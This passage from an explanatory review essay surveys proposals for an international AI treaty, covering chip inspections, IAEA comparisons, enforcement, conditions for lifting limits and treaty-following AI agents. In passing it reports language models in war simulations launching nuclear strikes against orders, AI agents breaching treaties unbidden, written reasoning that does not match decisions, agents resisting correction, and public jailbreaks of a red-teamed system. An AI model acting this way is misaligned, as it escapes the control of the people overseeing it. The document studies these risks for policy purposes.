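The second row shows a weakness. If inspectors miss a cluster of 1,000 chips, its owner could reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days, or in four months with 100 chips. But the limit is deliberately far below the level that Scher and colleagues expect to be dangerous. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take more than three years with 1,000 hidden chips. The low limit therefore protects the agreement against moderate cheating as long as the research ban holds.

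Existing models have become more worrying since Scher and colleagues wrote. They assumed that the AI systems of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on stopping new training. If AI systems are now automating that research, as Rendall and colleagues suspect, inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues warn would be more invasive and perhaps impossible.

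The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires a government to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours for a surprise inspection, but only after every member of the Executive Council has agreed. At first the only members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this weakness by having each superpower use its own spies and satellites, and by offering asylum to informants. A veto would also look suspicious, though it would not show what was inside the site.

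### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

The draft's closest model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments do not divert nuclear material from power stations to bombs. Scher and colleagues note that the agency monitors more than 700 declared facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country without nuclear weapons may run reactors if it lets inspectors in. Under the draft, a country could likewise keep its data centres and buy more chips if it accepted monitoring, which gives it a reason to join.

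The comparison holds best for the chips, since inspectors can count and seal them much as they do fuel rods. It is weaker for the limits on computing, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, while the computing needed for a dangerous model shrinks whenever somebody finds a better method. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also survived even though India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without signing it and North Korea left it to build its own. Scher and colleagues think that a single superintelligence anywhere could be as bad as a nuclear war, so their agreement would have to prevent every attempt to build one.

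Fujimoto and Benz also contrast AI with Soviet missiles. A 1987 treaty banned only one of two missiles that looked alike from the outside, so experts built a detector that told them apart by the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument exists for detecting an AI model's intentions. Fujimoto and Benz find a more discouraging parallel in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never had a formal verification system. Governments and private companies all over the world do biological research, and most of it has peaceful uses. The same is true of AI research, and software is even easier to hide than a laboratory.

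### Enforcement and withdrawal

When sanctions fail or time is short, the draft allows members to use cyberattacks and military strikes against a project that seems to be heading for superintelligence. This is close to the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and others predict, except that the other members promise not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues base this permission on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. That article refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not one. Members might agree among themselves to treat it as one, but their agreement would not bind countries that never signed, which the draft would also allow them to strike.

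A member may leave with 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it remains a possible target afterwards. These terms make leaving very unattractive, as Scher and colleagues intend, but they may also discourage governments from joining.

Scher and colleagues answer several other objections, including that tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. They reply that an aligned superintelligence controlled by one to ten people would be a greater danger. This will persuade only readers who expect superintelligence fairly soon, because others will see a definite loss of freedom weighed against a speculative one. Scher and colleagues also admit that the agreement would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead in AI.

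### When could the restrictions end?

The term "alignment" comes up again in treaties when governments want to lift the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest waiting until alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. But Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. Researchers would therefore have to show that a method works on superintelligence without having one to test it on.

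In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed arms control and environmental treaties, including those on nuclear weapons, warships and the ozone layer, and found none that specified what would have to be true of the world for the treaty to end. He then compared possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI. A fixed date is easy to verify but a poor guide to whether AI has become safe. He rates progress in safety research and in society's preparations high on accuracy as a guide, but only medium on verifiability.

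Inspectors could test whether outsiders can make a model misbehave. In an experiment that Finke cites, paid testers spent 3,000 hours attacking an AI system, and no tester got harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty council that had lifted its limits after the first result would have done so too early.

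Finke also expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition the treaty sets, whether or not this makes AI safer. If the condition were a long period without accidents, someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an accident. A panel of experts would be harder to fool, but governments might not accept its judgement on a question so important to their economies.

He proposes postponing the question. The limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for lifting them. If governments could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or end them. A government could also leave at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. His proposal would be easier to sign than MIRI's draft, which has no end date, but any government that wanted the limits to lapse would benefit from delay.

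### Agents that follow treaties

MIRI's draft imposes no obligations on alignment, whereas *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) would make alignment the obligation. It extends the idea of law-following AI to governments, whose AI agents would obey orders unless doing so would break a particular treaty.

Some scholars worry that an AI agent working for a government might break a treaty on AI for that government's benefit, even if no official had told it to. The other side could not tell whether the breach was deliberate and would probably assume that it was. Even an honest government would then struggle to make credible promises.

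Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that an agent could reason through the treaty in writing before it acts. Suppose two rivals have agreed that their agents will not interfere with each other's power grids, and a general orders an agent to find out how the other side's substations respond to false signals. The agent notices that the order may conflict with the treaty, so it considers whether a brief, harmless test counts as interference and looks up how the treaty's tribunal has used the word. It estimates a 30 percent chance of a breach. The treaty allows a risk of at most 5 percent, so the agent refuses and offers to work from published diagrams instead.

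AI systems may be good enough at law to apply a treaty. In 2025, researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in a leading student competition in international law, and judges gave them average to superior marks. But in another experiment, models correctly described how to identify customary law and then did not follow that method in their answers, so an agent's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that the proposal does not adequately address the probabilistic nature of the underlying models. If a country's agents made a million decisions a day that involved the treaty, and got one in 100,000 wrong, they would break it ten times a day, which is more often than human officials usually break treaties by mistake.

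Verification is the harder problem. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that AI agents that run on a treaty's text would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, because each government could trust the other's agents. They acknowledge that each government would first have to check that the other's agents run on the text and will continue to do so. A general could have a technician delete the text overnight. To rule this out, inspectors would need access to the military's AI models, which governments would probably guard more closely than their data centres.

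The proposal also conflicts with corrigibility. If a government can freely change its agents, their obedience to the treaty gives little more assurance than the government's own promise. If the agents resist such changes, the commitment is stronger, but the government can no longer correct them when they misread the treaty. One compromise would be to require both governments to approve any change to the treaty rules, while letting each one switch off its own agents.

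Maas and Olasunkanmi propose interpreting the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility so that a state is responsible for what its treaty-following AI agents do. A government could not then deny responsibility for its agents the way the United States did for the contras. It would therefore have a reason to deploy only agents that it could keep within the treaty.

### Will AI researchers shape arms control?

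Fujimoto and Benz published their paper in June 2026 to persuade AI researchers to help lead this work. They argue that arms control experts know how to negotiate but cannot verify what an advanced model will do. In simulations they cite, language models playing national leaders sometimes escalated without warning, and some launched nuclear strikes against orders. They suggest that each country might benefit from insisting that its enemies keep humans in control, since even an enemy officer may show the doubt or compassion needed in a case like Petrov's.

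One proposal would limit and monitor computing power for military AI only, which would interfere less with commerce than MIRI's draft. But armies increasingly buy their AI from companies, so a limit on military training runs might have missed the Anthropic chatbot that American forces reportedly used in Iran.

Experts have shaped arms control before. In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, the political scientist Emanuel Adler traced how American strategists and scientists in the late 1950s developed the idea that enemies share an interest in limiting weapons that tempt either side to strike first. Some of them advised or joined the Kennedy administration, which adopted much of their thinking. The idea then reached Moscow through scientific meetings and negotiations, and led to the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Soviet leaders had at first found it absurd to limit defensive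 weapons, but the American experts considered missile defences dangerous because a country that felt safe behind them might attack.

AI researchers have had this kind of influence in Europe, where Yoshua Bengio helped lead the drafting of rules on loss of control. Evidence of influence between Washington and Beijing is much thinner. Scher and colleagues called for a secure channel between American and Chinese AI officials in November 2025, and Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel ten months later. But governments have used hotlines since the Cuban missile crisis and had little need for MIRI to suggest one. Scher and colleagues also present their first steps as building on the nuclear statement that Biden and Xi had agreed, so in that case the researchers are the ones documented as borrowing from diplomats. Stronger evidence that researchers influenced diplomats would be a negotiator's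 testimony, or a treaty with wording taken from the researchers, as recital 110 has wording taken from the Bletchley Declaration.

Adler's experts also shared a theory of what made war more likely. AI researchers do not yet share a comparable theory, and their proposals range from a ban on superintelligence to threats of sabotage. Finke expects that a survey of American and Chinese experts on the risks and remedies would produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority. The strategists of the 1960s also had the advantage that governments owned the weapons, whereas companies lead AI development. In January 2026 the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said that they would favour a slower pace but doubted whether an international agreement was feasible.
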